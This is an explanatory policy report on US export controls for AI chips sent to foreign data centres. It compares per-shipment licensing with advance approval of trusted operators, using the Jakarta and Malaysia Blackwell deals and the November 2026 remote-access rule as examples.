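# Trusted-vendor status for cloud and data-centre operators abroad as an alternative to export licensing

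## AI chips, data centres abroad and the rules on exporting them

The United States restricts exports of the chips used to train and run advanced artificial intelligence, chiefly to keep them from China. But much of the demand comes from data centres in other countries, whose operators buy thousands of chips and rent out the computing power. The US government must decide how far to trust these operators. Officials can review every shipment and grant or refuse a licence for it, or they can review the operator once, impose conditions, and let it receive chips from then on without a licence for each delivery. Regulations and bills before Congress have used several names for this standing approval; "trusted status" is a convenient general term.

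The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. AI developers need them for training, when they build a model from very large datasets, and for inference, when the finished model produces answers for users. The main designers, Nvidia and AMD, are American, but the chips are made abroad, mainly at TSMC in Taiwan (Khawam, 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*).

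### The path of one order

In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced an order of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* retells the steps. Nvidia, in California, sold the chips to Aivres, a company that builds them into servers. Aivres sold 32 racks of 72 chips each, 2,304 in total, to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, for about $100 million. By October 2025 the racks were running at Indosat's site in Jakarta, and INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, was using them. Indosat owns and operates the machines, and INF Tech rents them over a network without taking possession of the chips.

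According to the Journal's sources, Aivres found INF Tech as a customer, and Indosat went ahead with the purchase only after the rental contract was signed. Anyone reviewing the sale could therefore have learned whom the chips were for, but no US official was required to ask. Lawyers told the Journal that the deal was legal. Nvidia said that its compliance team clears partners before they receive shipments. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* quotes a former assistant secretary of commerce who complained that the government was leaving due diligence to the companies. There was reason to check Aivres's ownership, which the company does not publish. By the Journal's account, a third of its parent belongs to Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers.

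A far larger plan in Malaysia was structured the same way. Aivres was to supply about 500 racks, worth some $2.5 billion, to Aolani Cloud for use by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* notes that Aolani then had only about $100 million of hardware and that it was not clear who would pay for the rest. The Decoder reported that a group of investors had set up Aolani in late 2023 under a Cayman Islands holding company, and that it had been leasing Nvidia's older H100 chips to ByteDance since February 2025. It may therefore be hard to tell from a purchase order who funds or uses a data centre.

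### Who runs the data centres

The best-known operators are the hyperscalers, a few very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Most are American, and they sell all kinds of computing services in many countries.

A neocloud is a smaller company whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nscale, in London, split off from a cryptocurrency-mining business in early 2024. At Glomfjord in Norway it has 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which it financed with a $105 million loan and rented to a Singapore company called Spring. Spring belongs to ByteDance, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026), and brought in nearly three quarters of Nscale's 2025 revenue of $33 million. Nscale's prospectus does not name its biggest customer. A neocloud can depend heavily on one supplier as well as one customer.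 *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the prospectus, describes Nvidia as Nscale's supplier, the holder of more than 5% of its shares (without votes) and potentially a large creditor. Hyperscalers also rent from neoclouds. In April 2026 Nscale agreed to provide Microsoft with more than 30,000 Nvidia chips at Narvik, also in Norway, in addition to what Microsoft already rents there.

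Data-centre landlords provide a building, electricity and cooling, and their tenants bring the servers. Equinix, Digital Edge and Princeton Digital Group operate this way in Indonesia. The industry measures facilities by electrical capacity, and KPMG's *Beyond capacity* (2026) lists 40 megawatts at Digital Edge's two facilities and 32 at a single Equinix one. A landlord need not be a party to the sale of the chips, and it may be unable to see what its tenants run. Landlords and tenants are not always independent of each other. The data centres for an earlier Nvidia project of Indosat's belonged to BDx Indonesia, a joint venture between Indosat, its subsidiary Lintasarta and an outside data-centre company, according to The Jakarta Post's *Pioneer in Indonesia, Indosat collaborates with NVIDIA for sovereign AI infrastructure* (2024).

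Trusting a state-backed operator comes close to trusting its government. Ooredoo, a telecoms group whose main shareholder is the Qatari state, is building a multibillion-dollar AI computing business with Nvidia and Nokia. It also bought 65% of Indosat in 2008 and still counts the merged company as an affiliate (Fortune, *Qatar Ooredoo, Nvidia, Nokia unveil multi-billion dollar AI compute platform*, 2026). The Jakarta order is therefore also linked to a foreign state, in this case Qatar rather than China.

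### The export rules

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern exports of American goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Advanced AI chips fall mainly under entry 3A090 of the EAR's control list, and computers that contain them under entry 4A090. The regulations cover exports from the United States, shipments from one foreign country to another ("reexports") and transfers within a foreign country. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that they also cover some goods that never enter the United States, if the maker used American technology, which is why a chip from a Taiwanese factory needs American permission to go to Shanghai.

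An export licence is permission from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a particular transaction with a particular recipient, often with conditions. Most trade does not need one. Where the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do require a licence, BIS reviews applications under a stated policy. Under a "presumption of denial", it refuses unless the applicant gives it strong reason not to, while under "case-by-case review" it weighs each application without that presumption. The choice of policy can determine whether exporters have a market at all. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation older than Blackwell, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

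Whether a sale needs a licence depends largely on the destination. The EAR sort countries into lettered groups, and a country can belong to several. Group D:1 is for national security concerns, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Many chip rules add Macau to D:5. Indonesia is in none of these groups, so Aivres could sell to Indosat in 2025 without a licence. (Since 19 November 2026 a new rule has required one for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia and four other countries.)

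Since November 2023, any company that is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is, has needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security repeated this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). If the Financial Times's account of Spring's ownership is correct, Spring would have needed a licence to buy the 2,304 chips in Norway, but it could rent them without one.

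### Measuring computing power

BIS needs a way to say which chips are advanced, and since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) it has used total processing performance, or TPP. The idea is to count how many operations a chip can perform in a second and to weight them by the length of the numbers involved, since arithmetic on longer numbers is more work:

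TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

(The regulation has a factor of 2 in front, because it counts a multiplication and the addition that follows as one step. Chipmakers count them as two, so their published figures already contain the factor.)

Nvidia lists a speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers for the faster version of its H100. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. TPP excludes sparsity, which halves the speed to 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by the length of the numbers, 8 bits, gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit figures give the same TPP because the speed is halved and the length is doubled. A TPP of 4,800 is enough by itself to bring a data-centre chip under the strictest part of 3A090, and the H100 has more than three times that.

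TPP can also be added up across a building, or across several that work as one. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule sets the threshold for a significant volume of computing power at a total of 12,000,000, which 758 H100s are enough to pass. The Jakarta racks would total about 36 million if their Blackwell chips were only as fast as H100s, and the actual total is higher because Blackwell chips are much faster.

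### Diversion and remote access

Chips abroad can end up serving the wrong people in two different ways, and much of the argument over trusted status depends on which one people have in mind.

Diversion is the movement of chips to a place or an owner that the rules do not allow. A buyer in a permitted country might ship the servers on to China, or a shell company might order them for a data centre that does not exist. High black-market prices encourage diversion. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips at $2.8 million.

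With remote access, the chips stay where the exporter said they would be, and a customer elsewhere uses them over a network. An inspector counting the racks at Indosat's site would find all 32. Remote access is easy to confuse with diversion, in which the chips themselves are moved. PC Gamer reported that the Indosat servers were going to China, which would have been diversion, but they were in Jakarta and only their computing power was supplied across the border.

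Diversion and remote access call for different checks. In May 2025 BIS gave exporters a list of warning signs, several of which Morgan Lewis quotes. An unknown delivery address points to diversion, as does an operator that cannot show its data centre has the power and cooling to run what it has ordered. A cloud company that cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China points to remote access. Physical checks help with diversion but do almost nothing about remote access, which calls for know-your-customer checks on who the customers are, who owns them and what they use the computing power for. Remote access is easier for a regulator to deal with in one respect, because the operator can cut a customer off, which is not possible with a chip that has already been moved elsewhere.

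### Why renting was not exporting

INF Tech's contract was lawful because of a position BIS took in 2009, long before companies rented GPUs to train language models. In October 2008 an enquirer had asked the agency about "grid" and "cloud" computing, in which customers run programs on someone else's machines over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied in an advisory opinion that the EAR apply when somebody ships or transmits a commodity, software or technology. A company that provides computing capacity sends its customer none of these, so the service is not subject to the EAR. Sending the customer controlled software or manuals would still be an export. But the provider is not the exporter of the results the customer takes away, and it has no duty to ask about the customer's nationality.

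An American who knew that a service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, still needed a licence. Another of BIS's answers matters more for trusted status. It concerned computers exported under a licence exception on condition that nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, did not use them, even remotely. BIS held that this condition continued to apply to the computers, although the service their owner sold was outside the EAR. It made an allowance for clouds in which nobody could tell which machine a given user was on. That allowance looks less generous for AI, where a contract like Spring's can cover a known set of chips. In principle, then, the US government could control remote access by attaching conditions to hardware before export, without regulating the service.

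The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) reaffirmed that a foreign customer who uses software on an American server without downloading it does not receive an export of that software. This applied even to some foreign governments that would have needed a licence to obtain a copy. DeButts (2014) counted it as the third such opinion and thought it completed the guidance for companies selling cloud services across borders.

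These were replies to particular letters, and in 2009 BIS warned that different facts might bring different obligations. But the same reasoning applied to Blackwell chips as to storage and office software, and the EAR did not generally stop a data centre from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the same chips would have needed a licence. The law firm Wiley describes the position this way in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), its alert on the November 2026 rule, which narrows the exemption without abolishing it. The scope for such access had already narrowed slightly in May 2025, when BIS warned foreign data centres that training AI models for Chinese customers could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, uses for which the EAR require a licence.

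There are four approaches to deciding who should be trusted with chips abroad. The first is to license each export, so that BIS judges the buyer and the intended use before anything ships. The second is to approve operators in advance. BIS has offered this since October 2024 through its Data Center Validated End User programme, which lets exporters supply an approved data centre without individual licences, as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. The third is to rely on vendors and the market, expecting companies like Nvidia to police their own partners. Downing reports that Nvidia has now imposed a 51% non-Chinese quota on its partners. The fourth is for governments to oversee the data centres directly, with officials who can check that the chips are still there and find out who is using them.

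## The case for licensing each export

If exports of advanced chips to Indonesia had needed a licence in 2025, Aivres would have had to tell BIS, before shipping its 32 racks, that Indosat was buying them and for what use. An honest application would have named INF Tech, and BIS could then have asked who owned Aivres.

The best argument for licensing is that the government can stop a bad deal by withholding permission while the seller still has the chips. Once the chips are running in Jakarta, for example, it needs the cooperation of the operator or the host country. Licensing also lets officials judge each order on the facts at the time. Anyone who had approved Aolani when it was a small company leasing out older chips would have known little about the business that was to take a $2.5 billion order.

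Licensing also limits the damage from a wrong decision. If BIS misjudges a buyer, the buyer gets only the chips on that licence, and officials can use whatever they have learned since when they review its next order. A mistaken standing approval lasts until somebody notices the mistake. This advantage shrinks as orders grow, though, because one wrong licence for all of Aolani's 500 racks could do as much harm as years of smaller mistakes.

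### From application to decision

BIS's *Part 750* sets out the licensing procedure. Its time limits date from 1996, and BIS did not change them in November 2026, when it amended ten other parts of the EAR. Under *Part 748*, the exporter files electronically or on a standard form. BIS registers the application once it is complete and then has nine days to ask for anything missing, check the exporter's classification of the goods, and act. It can approve the application, announce that it intends to refuse it, return it because the sale needs no licence, or refer it to other departments.

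BIS reviews the goods, the intended use, the reliability of every party to the transaction and any available intelligence. A vendor such as Nvidia can check a customer's papers and visit its site, but it cannot find out what US intelligence agencies know about the customer's owners.

The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application. Defense concentrates on goods that the EAR control for national security or "regional stability", and BIS uses regional stability as a ground for controlling advanced AI chips. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. A department that recommends refusal must give reasons and a legal basis. If a department sends nothing in that time, BIS treats it as having no objection.

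When the departments disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee, where the applicant may present information in person and the chair alone decides. A department that objects to the result can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, which the Secretary of Commerce chairs, and finally to the President. The Advisory Committee and the Board both decide by majority vote. A Senate-confirmed official must sign the first appeal, and the head of the department must sign any later ones.

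| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS decides or refers the application | 9 | 9 |
| Other departments make recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| The chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 74 |
| The Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
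| A department may appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

The steps add up to exactly 90 days, the limit for the government to settle an application or send it to the President. The real wait can be much longer, because BIS's *Operating Committee (OC)* gives the 14 days for the chair's decision as an average, not a limit, and the count of days stops in several situations, such as while the government waits for the applicant to answer a question.

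Two of these pauses are useful to the government when the buyer is a data centre. In a pre-licence check, officials establish who the recipient is and whether the statements in the application are true. If the buyer or its government obstructs the check, BIS takes that into account in its decision. If BIS would otherwise refuse the licence, it can also ask the host government, through the State Department, for an assurance about how the buyer will use the goods. Foreign governments and companies have a strong reason to cooperate because the chips have not yet shipped.

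Before BIS refuses a licence, it sends the applicant a letter with its reasons and any changes that would make it reconsider. The applicant then has 20 days to respond. A seller might save a deal by dropping one customer or cutting the number of racks, which a flat prohibition would not allow.

### What a licence permits

An export licence normally lasts four years and permits shipments up to a stated quantity and dollar value, to the parties and for the uses in the application. An operator could therefore receive several deliveries of racks over many months under a single licence. If a company named on the licence changes hands, the exporter should apply for a new one. The fixed ceiling on shipments distinguishes a licence from standing approval more than the frequency of official review does.

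BIS can add conditions to a licence, such as requiring reports from the recipient. The exporter must tell the other parties in writing which conditions apply to them and, if the licence requires it, collect their written acknowledgement. A false statement in the application makes the licence void from the day BIS issued it. BIS can revoke or suspend any licence without notice, and it can order a shipment already on its way to turn back or unload at a port of call.

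Licence conditions can be demanding, as they are for the H200. In January 2026, BIS (2026) allowed case-by-case review of exports of such chips to China and Macau, but only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Its announcement also listed conditions for applicants, including that the Chinese buyer had compliance procedures with customer screening, and that an independent party had tested the product's performance and security in the United States. Unlike product testing, customer screening concerns how the buyer runs its business, so an official who asks about it is already partly judging whether to trust the operator.

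### Chinese subsidiaries outside China

Officials can review a sale only if somebody applies for a licence, and for about a year some exporters were unsure whether they needed licences to sell to a large group of customers, the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The licence requirement of November 2023 covers these subsidiaries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had given the example of a cloud provider with its headquarters in China and its data centre elsewhere. In January 2025 BIS moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into another section of the Export Administration Regulations as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the scheme, so exporters had to work out whether the older requirement still applied.

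On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that it had not. The only part of the scheme it was declining to enforce was the part that covered other customers. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (Wise, Leonard and Young, 2026) advised exporters to trace every customer's ultimate owners, wherever the customer operates, and to consider voluntary disclosure if they might have broken the rules.

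It is unclear how many chips were exported without a licence in the meantime. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that administration officials disagreed about whether they had opened a gap, and whether companies had used it to ship Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. The article deserves some caution because it attributes a sentence to the guidance that does not appear in it. But BIS probably would not have issued guidance on a Sunday if everyone had understood the law, and the confusion counts against licensing as a safeguard.

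BIS added that bona fide operators who otherwise followed the EAR did not have to stop using or servicing the chips they had, "until further notice". The guidance also did not affect renting.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) restricted such rentals. As an interim final rule, it took effect at once, on 19 November 2026, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen this before. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as "an important step" in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole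 China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026).

The main provision, a new § 744.24 of the EAR, requires a licence to export advanced chips to any destination if the exporter knows that they are for a data centre that will give companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by choosing not to ask. Indirect access counts, so the requirement still applies if the Chinese customer goes through a reseller. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

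The threshold is about 760 H100s, or 95 of the eight-chip servers in which Nvidia commonly sells them. Eleven of the 32 Blackwell racks in Jakarta would together exceed it, even if their chips were no faster than H100s.

TPP measures speed, so a TPP threshold does not reflect how long a customer uses the chips. A customer with 700 H100s for a year gets more computing done than one with 7,000 for a month, but only the second is over the limit. Customers might also spread their work over several sites and stay below the limit at each. BIS has partly addressed this by counting "linked data centers" together, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one. A developer that runs separate jobs at unconnected sites may still stay under the limit. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating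 the computing they sell to D:5 customers from the rest, and it expects how sites are added together to be a key issue in the comments.

A data centre might begin with Indonesian customers and take on a Chinese one two years later. The EAR's definition of an in-country transfer includes a change in an item's use, even if the item doesn't move. BIS can therefore control the new rental by treating it as a transfer of the chips. Whoever makes the change, such as the owner or operator, must get a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale.

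The EAR normally exempt foreign-made goods, including servers, if controlled American content is a small enough share of their value. Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption is not available if anyone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show each user, because it does not think they pose the same threat. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, since TikTok depends on such a system. If ByteDance used rented chips only to recommend videos, the operator renting them out might not need a licence under § 744.24. But the same chips can train a language model, so an operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is using them for.

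Data centres that already provided such services before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough, and a disputed application can take all 90 days even if nothing pauses the review clock. The deadline appears to apply to Nscale, if the Financial Times is right that ByteDance owns Nscale's customer Spring and if Spring uses the chips for more than recommending videos. Nscale's 2,304 B200s at Glomfjord are well over the threshold, and § 744.24 applies worldwide, including in Norway.

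### Were the earlier rentals legal?

Operators with existing Chinese customers also have to worry about their earlier deployments. BIS made several statements in the rule about the legal status of past deployments that gave D:5 companies remote access, and Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable". Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* interprets the 2009 and 2014 advisory opinions as having left such access unrestricted.

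BIS describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls", which gives some support to the view that the old controls did not cover rentals. But the wording of the old controls leaves some room for the opposite view. Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence for chips that are "for" a company headquartered in China. If an operator buys chips only after a Chinese customer has contracted to use all of them, one could argue that they are for that customer, whoever owns the racks. On that reading, the Jakarta sale needed a licence. The counterargument is that BIS had let cloud companies build their businesses on its 2009 opinion for seventeen years.

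The operators' argument seems stronger, at least where they knew of no military or weapons-related use. Even so, an unresolved question about past conduct is awkward for a company that now has to ask BIS for a licence, because BIS will judge its reliability. It could be just as awkward for a company that later seeks trusted status.

### Five countries, with an exclusion for American companies

BIS used the older method of licensing by destination to prevent diversion. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company is involved, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also restored its earlier requirements for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and gave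 some shipments already in transit 30 days' grace.

Under the new requirement, an exporter needs no licence to sell chips in the five countries if the company that receives or uses them has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that somebody reports the shipment. According to Stan, the American companies report monthly. Morrison Foerster says the duty falls on whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips.

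This gives companies trusted status based on where they are headquartered, without an application. An American hyperscaler can receive any number of chips in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor must wait for a licence. The US government can investigate and punish a company more easily at home than abroad, and it can see from the reports where the chips went. But BIS does not examine the American company's security or customer checks before extending this trust, and a US headquarters is poor evidence of how well a company guards chips in Malaysia.

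The exclusion applies only to the requirement for the five countries. An American operator in Malaysia that rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese company still comes under § 744.24, like any other operator. Indosat, which is not American, would now need a licence for the Jakarta racks on two separate grounds, their destination and their user.

BIS also warned governments that if a country tolerates evasion of the rule, the Commerce Department may restrict imports from it, require more licences for chips going there or lower its standing in the export control system. The department may also put the people and companies involved on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign parties.

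Companies that cannot buy AI chips might try to design their own and have a factory in another country make them. If BIS has not approved the designer, the factory must presume that any advanced logic chips the designer orders are AI chips under 3A090 until the factory can show otherwise. In the November rule, BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and reduced the ways a factory can show this, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is.

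### After the chips arrive

The great advantage of a licence is that officials decide using current information, but the main problem is that they decide only once and the data centre then runs for years. They can be right about a buyer in March and know nothing about the customer it signs in September.

Defenders of licensing can answer that conditions bind the recipient after delivery. This helps, but the exporter is responsible for meeting the conditions, except where BIS directs them at another party, and a server maker like Aivres has no obvious way to find out what its customer does with the racks a year later. BIS can revoke the licence, which stops further shipments but does not switch off chips that are already running. Under Part 750, if the goods later become exportable without a licence, the recipient also no longer has to observe conditions that would not apply to such an export.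 BIS has changed its policy on AI chips several times since January 2025, and a future relaxation could free recipients from conditions they accepted to obtain thousands of chips already installed.

The change-of-use provision in § 744.24 is a better answer, because it applies even if no one attached a condition. It covers chips that went abroad without a licence and operators that have never dealt with BIS. But it works only if the operator applies for permission before taking on a profitable customer, or if the US government finds out that it has not. Officials in Washington would learn of a new rental contract in Jakarta only from a report, an informant, an inspection or a newspaper.

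The threat of losing future chips gives operators a reason to comply. A growing neocloud orders more hardware every few months, and each application lets BIS ask what happened to the last delivery. This threat is probably the strongest influence licensing has on an operator's later conduct, but it is much weaker for a company that has filled its data centre and can earn money from the same chips for years without ordering more.

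BIS could ask for more with each application, requiring every buyer to show how it screens customers, as BIS did for the H200, and to report regularly on who is using the chips. But most of the answers would be about the operator, not the order. A company that placed ten orders in two years would have to prove the same things ten times and wait for a decision each time.

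## The case for approving operators in advance

BIS could instead examine once, in more depth than a 30-day review of an order allows, who owns an operator, how secure it is and how it screens customers. It could then spend its time checking whether the operator keeps its promises.

Approving the operator also puts the duties on the company best able to carry them out, because the operator, unlike the exporter, deals directly with the customers. In return for a steady supply of chips, BIS can require the operator to turn away certain customers, report on the rest and admit inspectors.

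An approved operator has a lot to lose if BIS withdraws its approval, because it signs power contracts and promises capacity to customers long before the chips arrive. It would then have to return to applying for a licence for each order, with perhaps 39 days of waiting each time and no certainty of approval. Refusing a licence is a weaker threat, because a company that never had a dependable supply has not built its business around one.

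A mistaken approval can last for years, so the case for approving operators in advance depends on how much officials learn before approval and how soon they hear about later changes. BIS had to settle both points when it opened a programme for data centres in October 2024.

### Who could apply

BIS built the Data Center Validated End User (Data Center VEU) programme on one it had run since 2007 for companies in China and India. According to the rule, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024), the aim was "quick and reliable" exports to data centres that BIS had already checked. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2024) explained that the goods, name and address had to match the operator's entry on BIS's list. An approval could cover almost any controlled equipment a data centre needs, but not military items or goods that the EAR control for missile technology or crime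 control reasons. BIS set no general limit on quantity.

Either the operator or a company that wanted to supply it could apply for approval. The data centre had to be in a country outside Group D:5 to which exports of advanced chips required a licence. In 2024 that meant mainly countries in Groups D:1 and D:4, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Indosat could not have applied for its site in Jakarta, because chips could go to Indonesia without a licence.

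This limits what BIS can learn from any such programme. An operator will share its records only if the alternative is worse, so trusted status is worth no more to it than relief from the licence requirement. Even where exporters needed licences, nobody had to apply for the status. BIS promised that a refusal would not create new licence requirements or make the operator ineligible for licences. That removed one reason for honest companies not to apply, but an operator with customers who might worry BIS could keep using licences instead. BIS expected the rule to produce only ten applications.

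### What the operator had to disclose

The operator had to list its current and potential customers, unless a law or exceptional circumstances prevented it. It also had to describe any business or corporate ties to organisations blacklisted by the Commerce, Treasury or State Department. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, which sets out what an application should contain, allowed officials to ask for more information during the review.

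Much of the application concerned security. The operator described how it guarded each site, which employees could enter the building or log in to the machines, and how it would investigate and report an incident. It explained the design of its network and named its service providers. If it sold cloud services, it also had to show how it identified its tenants and controlled their access.

A less routine requirement was that the operator state how much computing power each intended use needed. Officials could compare that figure with the size of the order. If a company wanted 30,000 chips for a project that needed 5,000, they could ask what the rest were for.

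The operator also had to show how it would keep prohibited technology and vendors out of its supply chain and how it trained its staff in export controls.

If Indonesia had been eligible and Indosat had applied for approval before buying its 32 racks, it would have had to name INF Tech as a customer, as it would in an honest licence application. It might also have had to explain why it chose Aivres as its supplier, given Inspur's stake in Aivres's parent, although it is not clear that Aivres would have counted as a prohibited vendor. The application would also have described how Indosat vets its staff and records what its tenants do, which a licence application normally does not.

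### Four departments and a host government

The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State decided on applications together, in a committee that Commerce chaired. They considered the operator's record under US export controls, its relationships with American and foreign companies, and its ability to prevent both diversion and misuse of its computing power. Officials could visit the site first if they thought it necessary.

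CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, a copy of the committee's procedures, shows that approval had to be unanimous, so any one department could block it. In licensing, the chair of the Operating Committee can overrule a department. The stricter test makes sense for a decision that covers years of exports. Removing an operator took a majority, which meant three votes if only the four departments voted.

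The committee also considered whether the host government had assured the United States that the operator would use the technology safely and securely, and how good that government's export controls were. BIS told interested operators that their governments would need to approach the Commerce and State Departments. A well-run company could therefore fail to win approval because its government would not give the assurance, or because US officials did not believe it. The United States benefited because it would have a government to complain to if chips went missing.

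BIS put the terms in an approval letter, with conditions to suit the risks. Its example conditions included inspections by US officials, a ban on access for anyone working for a company on the Entity List, and a limit on the computing power that the operator could provide to "entities or countries of concern". The last condition used the method that BIS's 2009 opinion had left open, and it came two years before BIS restricted remote access more generally.

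### Duties after approval

Before the first shipment, the exporter had to get the operator to certify how it would use the goods and that it would comply with the programme. The exporter also had to tell the operator in writing which goods it was sending under the approval, so that neither could later claim not to know the terms.

The operator could use the chips only at its own facility in an approved location. It could move them within the country only to another of its own approved sites, and needed BIS's permission to send them abroad. The words "own facility" may have been a problem for neoclouds that rent their buildings. For companies in China and India, BIS also accepted facilities under their "effective control", but it did not offer this alternative for data centres.

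By 15 July and 15 January each year, the operator had to report which chips it had, when they had arrived and who had received them. It also had to describe how it was using its computing power, list its current customers and say what each was doing. An ordinary licence does not automatically require such reports.

Half-yearly reports could still miss short-term customers, since one that arrived in February and left in May did not have to appear on July's list of current customers. BIS partly addressed this by treating the statements in the application as continuing, so the operator had to report any material change promptly. A large new Chinese customer would surely be a material change. But the operator would first decide for itself what was material, and officials could discover an omission only by examining its records or visiting, both of which it had to allow.

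An approved operator could not use the chips for activities that BIS restricts under part 744 of the EAR. BIS has since added its remote-access rule, § 744.24, to that part. So if the programme still exists, an approved operator would presumably need a licence before renting more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese company.

BIS could revise, suspend or revoke an approval, in whole or in part. The rule did not list specific grounds, so BIS could act on worrying news about an operator's owners even if the operator had broken no condition. That discretion also made the status less secure for the operator. As with licences, BIS could not disable installed chips by revoking an approval, and the approval's conditions would lapse if BIS later stopped requiring a licence for those chips in that location.

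### Universal and national status

BIS rewrote the programme in January 2025 in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a licence for the most powerful chips worldwide, with exceptions. The details below come from AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online collection of AI policies.

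Companies from the United States and 18 close allies and partners, including Japan, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, could receive chips in any of those places under a licence exception. D:5 countries and Macau remained under a presumption of denial. Every other country had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, which BIS could double if the country's government gave assurances. Once licensed exports had used up the allocation, BIS would refuse further applications. A separate exception let a single buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

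Trusted status would have been much more valuable under this scheme, because an approved operator's chips did not count against the country's allocation. BIS split the status into a universal one for companies from the close allies and a national one open more widely.

| | Universal status | National status |
|---|---|---|
| Who was eligible | Companies with headquarters and ultimate parent in the US or a close ally | Companies from almost anywhere outside D:5 and Macau |
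| Where it applied | Any country outside D:5 and Macau | One country per approval |
| Limit on computing power | Shares of the operator's total | A fixed amount per company in each country |
| Customer list | Not required | Required in the application and twice a year |
| Agreement between governments | Not a condition of eligibility | Required for companies from outside the close allies |

The owner of the chips applied for the status. If another company operated them, that company needed the status too, so an investor with a clean record could not buy chips for an operator that BIS had never examined.

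BIS aimed to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days. But a universal operator had to give 180 days' notice before chips went to a data centre in a new location, and 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. The first delivery to a new site could therefore take longer than a disputed licence application. Operators saved time on later deliveries, which needed no further notice.

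BIS now asked for less information about customers. In October 2024 it had wanted every operator to supply a customer list and a half-yearly description of what each customer was doing. Now it required the list only from national operators, and it had dropped the description. A British or American company with universal status could have rented chips in Malaysia to a customer whose name BIS did not know.

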